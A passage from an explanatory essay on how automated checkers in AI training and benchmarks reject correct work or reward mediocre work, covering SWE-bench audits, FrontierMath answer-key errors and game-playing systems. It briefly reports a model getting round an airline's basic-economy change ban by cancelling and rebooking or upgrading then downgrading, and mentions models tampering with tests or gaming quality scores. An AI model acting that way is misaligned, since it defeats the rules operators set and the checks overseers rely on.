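More accurate verdicts on some of the work can remove the ceiling, even if the main checker remains faulty. For the 60% and 90% methods with f = 0.4, if an exact checker replaces the faulty one for a share e of the training steps, the better method's average reward becomes 0.9(1 − 0.4(1 − e)), which exceeds 0.6 once e is more than one sixth. One step in ten would not be enough here, although it was enough to undo the plateaus in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. If the faulty checker rejects everything the better method produces, the exact one has to cover more than two thirds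 of the steps. The same arithmetic applies to rechecking rejected work, as in *TinyV*. The second checker has to accept more than a sixth of the better method's wrongly rejected results when f is 0.4. When f is 1, it has to accept more than two thirds, so it must recognise most of the correct work that the specifier never anticipated.

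## How often checkers in use reject correct work

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers broke the checker on purpose. Error counts for checkers in real use come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare finished models. A benchmark's checker works like a training checker, but its result only goes into a score and doesn't change the model. Benchmark audits can show how checkers written by experts come to reject correct work, and roughly how often, but they don't measure how often this happens during training.

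### Tests written for one code change

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a model can resolve real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It pairs each issue with the pull request that resolved it, meaning the set of code changes that a contributor proposed and the project's maintainers discussed and merged. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests from the project that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the contributor's fix. Others pass on both versions, and check that the model's fix hasn't broken the rest of the program.

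This method spares the builders from writing any tests, but the contributors wrote theirs to confirm that their own changes work, not to define a correct solution for anyone else. Their tests can therefore refer to any name, message or behaviour that a change introduces. The issue often leaves out what the contributor and the maintainers settled later, when discussing the pull request.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one function ignored its `copy` argument. Someone who reads only the report might reasonably make the argument work, but the maintainers chose to phase it out. The test requires a warning with particular wording, including the versions in which the argument became obsolete and will be removed. The maintainers arrived at that wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

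OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that might reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. On that strict count, 61.1% of tasks had tests that might fail a valid solution, and 38.3% had descriptions that left out too much. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems and acknowledged that this was probably overzealous. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Part of the gain came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

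### What the screening missed

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability, rose quickly and then slowed, with the best result going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

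OpenAI reported serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of tasks and shares of the full benchmark.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which enforce unstated implementation details | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests of features that the description never requested | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
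| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. Part of it, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds, and asking for a hint to appear in the diagram as, for example, `a : String`. The contributor who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports the function by name, although the issue doesn't mention it.

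Suppose a model's fix produces exactly the diagram the user wanted but gives its helper function another name. When the benchmark loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before running any of the tests. The fix fails, just as a poor fix without that function would. So f, the share of a method's correct results that the checker rejects, is close to 1 for every method that doesn't happen to include a function of that name. Designs that need no separate helper are especially likely to fail, because a model using one has no reason to write that function.

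Tests that are valid for a whole pull request can check for unrequested features when the task description covers only part of it. For example, the function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy, an algebra library, finds the solutions of xⁿ = a modulo p. The task description reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. But the pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

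Tasks like these can be repaired by loosening the test or extending the description, but the two repairs affect a trained model differently. If the pylint description specified a function called `get_annotation`, the checker would no longer reject correct work, because a solution without that function would be wrong. The model would still have to follow the contributor's design, whereas a test that examined only the diagram would let it choose its own. Both repairs would look equally successful in an audit that counts false negatives.

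### What the audit implies for scores

If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best result at the time was 80.9%, about 14 tasks lower. The flawed tasks would then account for most of the gap between the best result and 100%.

The share of tasks with overly strict tests could be higher than the audit suggests, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. On the other 362, o3's solutions usually pass, but the tests might still reject different correct solutions. For example, if a test imports a helper function with an obvious name that o3 tends to pick, o3 can pass, but a better model might fail because it picks a different name.

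For the same reason, 59.4% says little about how often tests are wrong in general. Tasks that a strong model keeps failing are exactly where flawed tests collect, and the concentration grows as models improve. Suppose a model solves a share s of tasks correctly and the checker rejects a share e of correct solutions at random, but never accepts a wrong one. The checker then fails 1 − s(1 − e) of all attempts, and the share of those failures that are the checker's mistakes is

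$$\frac{se}{1 - s(1-e)}.$$

When e is 10%, about 9% of the failures recorded for a model that solves half the tasks are correct answers. That share rises to 47% for a model that solves 90% of the tasks and to 83% for one that solves 98%. Although e is the same in each case, a failing verdict becomes weaker evidence of a wrong answer as models improve, and for the strongest model it mostly reflects a disagreement with the specifier.

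The same happens during training, where a growing share of the zeros a model receives are for correct work as it improves. Random errors still leave the update pointing the right way, as the previous section showed, but if the errors fall mainly on one method, they make up a growing part of what the model learns from.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic and come from the histories of other code projects. It withdrew that advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken.

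This audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts to solve them. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times by running the tests, inspecting the files and looking into why attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers assessed each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's findings. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

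Some of these tasks accept incomplete fixes rather than reject correct work. OpenAI sorted the problems into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts (which it had earlier called tests of unrequested features), misleading prompts, and tests that check too little. The engineers chose the last category as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' count is about 180 and the agents' about 170, or 25% and 23% of the benchmark. The two methods therefore disagreed mostly about tests that accept too much. They nearly agreed on how many tasks are unfair to reasonable solutions, although they didn't always give the same task the same label.

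Models can still pass some of the "broken" tasks. A model that failed all 170 tasks the agents' review classified as unfair could score at most 76.7%, but the best model on the benchmark scored 80.3%. It must have passed at least 26 of those tasks, or at least 36 going by the engineers' count. A model can pass an unfair task by luck, by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or by already knowing what the contributor did.

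### Passing by knowing the author's choice

OpenAI found direct evidence that GPT-5.2 used prior knowledge on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and included a plan to implement it. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes.

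If the 31 tasks are all among the 82 flawed ones, as seems likely, the highest possible score rises from 83.6% to about 90%, but only for a model that has seen the right documents.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for this kind of memory. For each task, GPT-5 questioned each model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went, while a judge model rated how much the model revealed about the task. Another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the contributor's code or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from inside the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the new pattern that Django uses to validate usernames.

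This makes the scores harder to interpret, since a model can gain points from having read the solution. It also affects whether a checker limits a model to its author's ideas, because solutions pass an overly strict test only if they match choices the contributor made but didn't mention. A model can match those choices by remembering them or by getting good at guessing what a maintainer would do. If a developer trained a model on the Django task, only rollouts that added `edit_only` would get reward, even if others solved the stated problem.

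Guessing what maintainers want has some value, because code that follows a project's habits is easier for the project to use. But once a model has matched the contributor's choice, it gets no reward from the checker for finding a better one.

OpenAI tested for memorised answers and found much less memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a whole solution word for word. Memory is therefore a weaker explanation for the passes on its unfair tasks, and educated guessing from nearby code is a more likely one. The investigating agents were supposed to judge which details a model could infer from the code, but they may sometimes have underestimated what a strong model can infer.

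### Answer keys

A stored answer doesn't restrict the method, but it can be wrong, and a checker can fail to recognise a correct answer in another form. Xu and colleagues measured the second problem in *TinyV*. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six sets of physics questions for each problem separately. Physicists with expertise in each subfield first checked that the question was well posed and the stored answer correct, and recorded a benchmark error if either check failed. They then judged the model's answer, allowing for equivalent expressions and any convention consistent with the question, and recorded a grader error if the grader had rejected a correct answer.

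Many of the benchmark errors the auditors repaired were omissions. A question might lack a boundary condition or not specify a convention, so that more than one answer was defensible but the key held only one. The auditors added the missing information where they could in two of the sets, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, and dropped such questions from the other four. After experts regraded the answers, the best models scored close to the top of the leading physics benchmarks.

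FrontierMath shows how inaccurate an answer key can be even when specialists write it. The research organisation Epoch AI built it from hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python program that returns the answer as a number or an algebraic object, so differences in notation should cause far less trouble than in *TinyV*. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

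Other mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem. In a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI found errors in about one in 20. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI later put the known uncorrected errors at 2% but assumed 10% to be on the safe side. On that assumption, it estimated that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

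The true error rate was several times higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in an update to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, and planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. A month later, it published the corrected benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

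Errors were slightly less common in the hardest problems. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems (43%) in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 19 of 50 (38%) in Tier 4, the research-level set. It removed a larger share of problems from Tier 4 (7 of 50) than from Tiers 1 to 3.

Epoch AI's change log doesn't divide these errors into wrong answers and faulty questions. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. One would expect higher scores if the old key had been rejecting correct answers. Dropping problems that had no valid answer would also raise scores, but removing 12 of 350 can't raise an overall score by much. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

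Some of the problems that Epoch AI had counted as too hard for models probably had faulty answer keys or questions. The number can't be determined, because the models also improved in the meantime. Anyone who assumes the key is correct will count its errors as the model's.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first of FrontierMath's public example problems contained a formula that made no sense. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed, and Epoch AI's website now has a corrected version. But he objected to calling the whole problem nonsense, because he had heard that models had tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers. If so, those models had worked out what he meant despite the faulty formula. As with `edit_only`, a model does better on a question like this by guessing what the specifier intended.

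The second reviewers may have found so few errors because reviewers rarely have time to solve such hard problems from scratch, and are more likely to check that the author's argument looks sound. A strong model can attempt every problem many times, and when it keeps reaching the same answer and the key has a different one, a person has reason to look more closely. Keys to competition problems are mostly right, as noted in the first section, but FrontierMath's problems were new and few people had ever tried to solve them, which leaves much more room for mistakes.

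### Checks on what an agent leaves behind

Agent benchmarks often use final-state checks. τ²-bench (also written tau2-bench) simulates customer service for businesses such as airlines. One model plays the customer, and the agent under test has a policy to follow and tools for changing bookings.

The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, but Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways to grant requests for them. It cancelled a booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. It also noticed that passengers could change their cabin class, and that the ban on changing flights applied only to basic economy. So it could upgrade the customer, change the flights, and then move them back down if they wished. Its reasoning showed concern for the customers, one of whom needed to travel after a death in the family.

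Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task from this benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The model "failed" the task as written but, according to Anthropic, came up with a better solution for the user. If the aim is to help the user within the existing rules, the checker rejected correct work.

The airline, however, might think the check was right to fail the model, even though the check's author had probably not thought of the model's method. The airline presumably bans changes to basic economy tickets so that customers who want flexibility will pay more for it, and the model found a way to make the change anyway.

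A customer who upgrades pays the difference in fare and gets a ticket that allows changes, which is more or less what the airline is selling. If the model then moves the customer back to basic economy, the upgrade has served only to get around the ban on changes. The policy permits both, but a check that compares the final booking with the one its author expected marks both as mismatches, so it can't distinguish a good idea from an evasion.

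This makes the case different from `get_annotation`, where hardly anyone would argue that a working fix with another function name is wrong. To count false negatives in τ²-bench, an auditor must first decide whether success means serving the customer's interest, following the policy's wording or fulfilling its purpose. Training against the original check would discourage the model from searching for such routes, including legitimate ones that the author had missed. Training against a check that accepted these routes would encourage the model to look for gaps in policies, which many businesses would not want.

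Anthropic also describes a failure that needs no such judgement. An audit of Terminal-Bench, which gives agents technical jobs such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source code, found tasks that ask for a script without specifying where to save it. The tests check only one location, so an agent can write a correct script and still fail. Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything the checker examines, and that two experts in the field independently reach the same verdict on an attempt.

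Some checks inspect the agent's actions as well as the result. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent has to fix a security flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. Besides running tests, the checker requires the agent to have read a file in a certain folder, used an editing tool and run the tests itself. An agent that fixed the flaw without taking all of these steps would fail. Anthropic says the example is meant to show what is possible, and that most coding evaluations rely on tests plus a model's assessment of code quality.

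Checking the agent's steps can still be legitimate. For example, one checker for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity first. An agent that skips this step may leave the database in the right state, but it has done the job wrongly. The specifier has to decide which steps are part of the task and which are just how they would have done it.

### From benchmarks to training

OpenAI, Epoch AI and Anthropic were all describing evaluations, and error rates in training sets could be higher or lower. The previous section's measurements on training data, from *TinyV* and from Zhu and Kang's database questions, both involve comparing an answer with a reference. For whole codebases and agent tasks, the benchmark audits give a rougher estimate of the error rates in training.

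Training tasks built from merged pull requests, as SWE-bench's tasks were, come with tests that contributors wrote for their own changes. Training sets are usually much larger than 500 tasks, and having three engineers read each task is expensive, so the closest comparison may be the original SWE-bench. Reviewers thought the tests in 61.1% of its tasks might reject valid solutions. That figure counts tasks, though, and a task with one questionable test may still accept most correct solutions.

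Developers can find some of the worst cases with little effort. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. It also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable. Neither method helps much with the pylint task, because the contributor's own fix is a reference solution that passes the tests, and the failure rate falls below 100% as soon as a model remembers or guesses the name. A reference solution shows that the checker accepts at least one correct answer, but not whether it accepts others.

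In training, a task like this one can teach the model the contributor's choice of name. Suppose every rollout for the pylint task contains a working fix, but only one in 50 names its helper function `get_annotation`. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance that at least one passes is about 28%. If exactly one passes, the update strongly reinforces it, whether its fix is the best of the 16 or the worst, and pushes the model away from the 15 other working fixes. Tasks repeat during training, so the model will probably learn the name.

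## What a pass leaves unrewarded

Even if no checker rejected correct work, every solution that passed would still get the same top reward, whether it was barely adequate or excellent.

Suppose a task asks for a function that takes a customer's name and returns that customer's orders from a database. The tests check that the function returns the expected orders for several names. They don't cover speed or readability, and they never submit a "name" that contains database commands. The table shows the reward and advantage, in that order, for each rollout in a group of four at two points in training.

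| Rollout | The code | Early in training | Once D stops crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe and clear, takes 2 milliseconds | 1, +0.58 | 1, 0 |
| B | Pastes the name into the database command, so an attacker can run commands of their own | 1, +0.58 | 1, 0 |
| C | Safe, but reads every order in the database and takes 900 milliseconds | 1, +0.58 | 1, 0 |
| D | Like A, but crashes if the customer has no orders | 0, −1.73 | 1, 0 |

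The early update reinforces B's security hole and C's slowness as strongly as A's good design. It pushes hardest against D, which is one line away from being as good as A. The update also discourages D's sound parts, because the whole rollout shares one advantage. Once all four pass, every advantage is zero, and the model keeps writing code like B and C about as often as before.

A time limit would only partly help. C would still pass a one-second limit. A 100-millisecond limit would exclude C but would reward a program that takes 90 milliseconds as much as one that takes 2.

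The reward can also favour the worse version. Suppose the model passes the tests 90% of the time when it writes the safe query, which takes more code, and 95% of the time when it writes the unsafe shortcut. The shortcut earns more reward on average, so training moves the model towards it, and the developer sees the pass rate rise. Training will make any flaw that the tests miss more common if the flaw makes passing easier.

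### When every rollout passes

Saturation is gradual. If a model passes a task with probability q, all 16 rollouts in a group pass with probability q¹⁶, which is 19% when q is 0.9, 44% when it is 0.95 and 85% when it is 0.99. The reward signal therefore fades as the model becomes reliable, and what remains still only separates passing from failing.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) measured how often this happens in an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Of the 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced a group with no differences in reward, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures include groups in which every rollout failed, so only part of the total is saturation.

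Some methods, including the GRPO variant DAPO, discard such groups (*COPO*, 2025). A task the model has mastered then drops out of training, and any flaws in the model's usual solution remain.

To see what a model can still learn from problems it has mastered, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained only on the MATH problems that a model had solved eight times out of eight, about 4,300 of them. Plain GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Scores still rose probably because the filter lets through some problems that the model sometimes fails. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it eight times out of eight.

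Yang and colleagues then tried to restore a signal. The most effective method was to ask the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in each group of eight, which raised the averages to 31.5 and 41.2. This brings back the contrast between right and wrong solutions, but it still gives every correct solution the same reward. Two other methods used a language model as a judge to rank correct solutions. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning left the smaller model slightly better than plain GRPO and the larger one slightly worse. Rewarding solutions for differing from the others in their group left both models worse.

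Researchers disagree about how much a model can still learn from saturated problems. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated half of each group of attempts by sampling more evenly from the model's likely next words. After training on the whole MATH set with this method, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 41.7% of the AIME 2025 competition problems per attempt, against 26.6% with plain GRPO. When Yang and colleagues applied the same method to their mastered problems, that model did worse than with plain GRPO. The difference in training sets may explain the disagreement. Even plain GRPO improved on the untrained model's 21.5% in Liang and colleagues' experiments, so "too correct to learn" overstates the problem somewhat.

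The plateaus that Egashira and colleagues found with checkers that accept wrong answers are also a form of saturation.

Benchmarks saturate too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system on SWE-bench Verified passed 97% of the tasks as of 1 September 2026. It failed 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged flawed. At that level, pass rates are very little help in telling which of two systems writes better code.

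### Flaws that nobody thought to test

*Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for the maintainability of AI-written code, includes a small task in which a C++ project uses a function called `add` in many places. The agent has to make the function work first for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, then for very large whole numbers. One definition can cover every type, but 17 of the 23 agent configurations wrote a separate copy for each. Every unit test passes either way, so the tests don't detect the duplication. It can cause bugs later, when somebody has to change all the copies and misses one.

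The benchmark detects the copies because its builders added a second check on the structure of the code. A developer could do the same in training, but only for problems that somebody had already identified. A structural check that was too specific would be another overly strict test, like the one that required a function called `get_annotation`.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026), which follows agents as they develop a project over many steps, describes subtler cases in which the tests passed. Some agents put a fix in the wrong part of the program, where it worked but broke the division of labour between components. Others suppressed a whole class of behaviour to make a failing test pass when a narrow fix was possible. In another case, a local choice of algorithm made a function less useful to the other programs that rely on it.

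Developers can add a reward for a quality they know they want. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) builds on a training method that adds a security score to the share of unit tests passed. The original method got this score from a program that scans code for known weaknesses. The paper replaced the scan with actual attacks, so a solution loses its security reward only if an attack succeeds against it. Generating new attacks at every step would have taken a lot of computation, so a language model wrote a fixed set for each of the 655 training tasks after reading solutions by the untrained model. Each set therefore targets mistakes the model made before training, and the model keeps the full reward if it later makes a different one.

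Models can also game an added quality score. Kadam's review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code finds that optimising a single automated measure of quality encourages this. Some fixes satisfied a code scanner but not human reviewers, and some models trained by reinforcement learning ended up writing trivial code.

Other blind spots let plainly wrong work through. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), researchers who added tests to SWE-bench in 2025 found 36 tasks with too few tests and 345 patches that had wrongly counted as passing. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, had already shown the same weakness in the tests for short functions, and tests that check too little were also among the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends writing plausible bad patches, such as one that handles only the common case, and keeping the tests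 that reject them. The method works as far as the specifier can imagine bad patches. (A model may also cheat deliberately, for example by tampering with the tests, but a blind spot does harm even when the model is making an honest attempt.)

### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with the judgement of the people who maintain the code in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The agents used five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which patches were human-written.

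The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the agents' pass rates, compared with 35 points before it, and roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. The results were similar when METR counted any patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the rejections weren't just about finishing touches.

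Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had accepted incorrect work. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Even a test suite that caught every incorrect patch would pass these, unless somebody wrote a check for style.

On 27 issues, the maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues. A sample of 27 can't rule out a true rate of one in ten or more. Still, the tests passed unacceptable work far more often than they failed acceptable work on this benchmark, whose builders had tried to screen out unfair tests.

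METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. If so, the models could already write better patches than they submitted. Training that rewarded only passing could explain this, but METR's data can't establish the cause because the companies also train their models in other ways.

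Comparisons between models don't establish the cause either. METR found that code quality improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. METR also found some evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than pass rates, but the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were state of the art on release.

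*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compares an older and a newer model from each of two companies on 300 SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108, while DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133 and DeepSeek R1 solved 79. On the tasks that both models from a company had solved, two code-analysis programs showed no consistent improvement in the newer model's patches. The newer Claude model's patches used about 0.7% more processor time and 2% more memory.

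That is weaker evidence of stagnation than it may seem. One of the two programs gave identical results for both Claude models on 66 of 71 tasks, so there were too few differences for a statistical test to detect anything. SWE-bench patches are also small (the newer Claude model typically changed three lines), so their quality has little room to vary. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that only the newer model could solve.

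Kadam tested 13 current models on a wider range of tasks. More capable models wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, but not more efficient. The efficiency result fits the idea that qualities the tests ignore don't improve, but the other two results show that they can, whether through rewards the developers added or as a by-product of general ability. Even so, on SusVibes, a set of security-sensitive tasks from real projects, the strongest agents produced, on about four in ten tasks, code that worked but was insecure.

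### A ceiling on each task is not a ceiling on the model

Although each task has a ceiling, a model trained on many authors' tasks can become far more capable overall than any one author. Suppose a thousand specialists each write 20 tasks and can reliably solve only their own, taking a day over each. A model that learns to solve all 20,000 in minutes hasn't improved on any author's solution, but it can do something that none of the authors can. It may also combine methods from different specialists on problems that none of them posed.

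Having many authors can also improve the quality of individual solutions. In the database example, the safe query passed 90% of the time and the unsafe shortcut 95%. Suppose that a share t of the training tasks includes an attack that the shortcut fails, and that the model can't tell which tasks these are. The shortcut then earns 0.95(1 − t) on average, while the safe version still earns 0.9. Training favours the safe version as soon as

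$$t > 1 - \frac{0.90}{0.95} = \frac{1}{19}.$$

If just over one author in 19 thinks of the attack, the model learns to write safe queries for all the authors' tasks. This fails if the model can recognise the tasks that include an attack, because it can write safe queries only for those. It also fails when nearly all the authors overlook the same attack, because writing more tasks doesn't correct an oversight they share.

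### Contests with known answers

Programming contests are a good test of this reply because the problem-setters normally solve each problem before the contest. A judging program then runs each contestant's code on prepared tests within a time limit. Since the problems are new, a system that does well must be applying what it learned on other problems.

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a five-hour contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, the system combined general-purpose models, none of them trained for the contest. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to the programmer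 Simon Willison that the system could run code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). Google's Gemini solved 10 problems. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that these included one that no university team solved, which Gemini finished within half an hour.

The result at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 was more one-sided. The algorithm division has some of the hardest contest problems anywhere, and the 12 human finalists were among the best in the world. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. One problem took the system about three hours and several failed attempts. A researcher at OpenAI said that its systems couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

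OpenAI hasn't said how much of this ability came from training against tests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives more detail about two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which were trained on 22,000 selected problems. The smaller one learned from worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, and its score on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, rose from 130 to 291 points. It reached 468 when it could also generate many solutions, evaluate them and refine them. A system built on the larger model then attempted the 2026 IOI problems under the same time, internet and submission limits as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best student's 498.27.

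After training on thousands of existing problems, the larger model outscored every human contestant on new ones. It had learned only from worked solutions, without reinforcement learning, so its win doesn't show what training against checkers can achieve.

All of these systems beat contestants who were working under time limits. The setters had much more time and already had solutions, and the systems succeeded by passing the tests the setters had prepared. Someone had already solved even the problems that no contestant solved. At the olympiad, the setters' full solutions would normally earn all 600 points, and the winning system scored less than that. The results are strong evidence that models can become faster, more reliable and broader than the people who write their tasks, but they don't show a model finding a better solution than the setters had.

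Some of the accepted programs may have been better than the setters' own, but a judge that only accepts or rejects programs would not have shown this. AtCoder's heuristic division could show such a difference, because contestants there compete for the highest score on an open-ended task. OpenAI's system won that division too. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's entry a year earlier, told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026).

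## Why the rules of a game did not limit game-playing systems

The contest systems beat their human competitors on problems that the problem-setters had already solved. In board games, nobody knew the best play in advance, and computer systems still overtook the strongest players. Even a weak player can write down the rules of Go or chess, so these systems exceeded expert skill with a checker that took no expert skill to write.

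### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. One of its neural networks, the policy network, had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. It then played against itself, and training reinforced the winning side's moves. Another network learned to estimate which player would win from a given position. During a match, a search procedure used both networks to try out possible continuations before each move.

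Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol startled the commentators. Google wrote after the match that, based on its data, a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing it. A statement quoted by Google Arts & Culture attributes that figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is a prediction by a network trained on expert play, not a count from human games. About 325 points were still empty, so the predicted chance was roughly 30 times lower than that of picking the move at random. Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so a figure this low marks a move as unconventional but not beyond a human player.

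The search procedure explains how AlphaGo could play a move that its own network thought no expert would choose. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for the next version of the program and describe the original's as almost identical. At each step the search follows the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus

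$$U = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position and c is a constant. A move with a probability of 10% has, after 999 tries, the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000. Human habit decides what the search looks at first, but with enough tries the results take over.

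AlphaGo also had to recognise that the resulting position was good. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned this in self-play, and might never have done so if those games had not happened to explore similar moves.

In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started with random moves, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Before each move it ran a search, and training adjusted the network to match the moves the search selected and to predict the winner. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then shifted to variations they had not known.

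Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games alone. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

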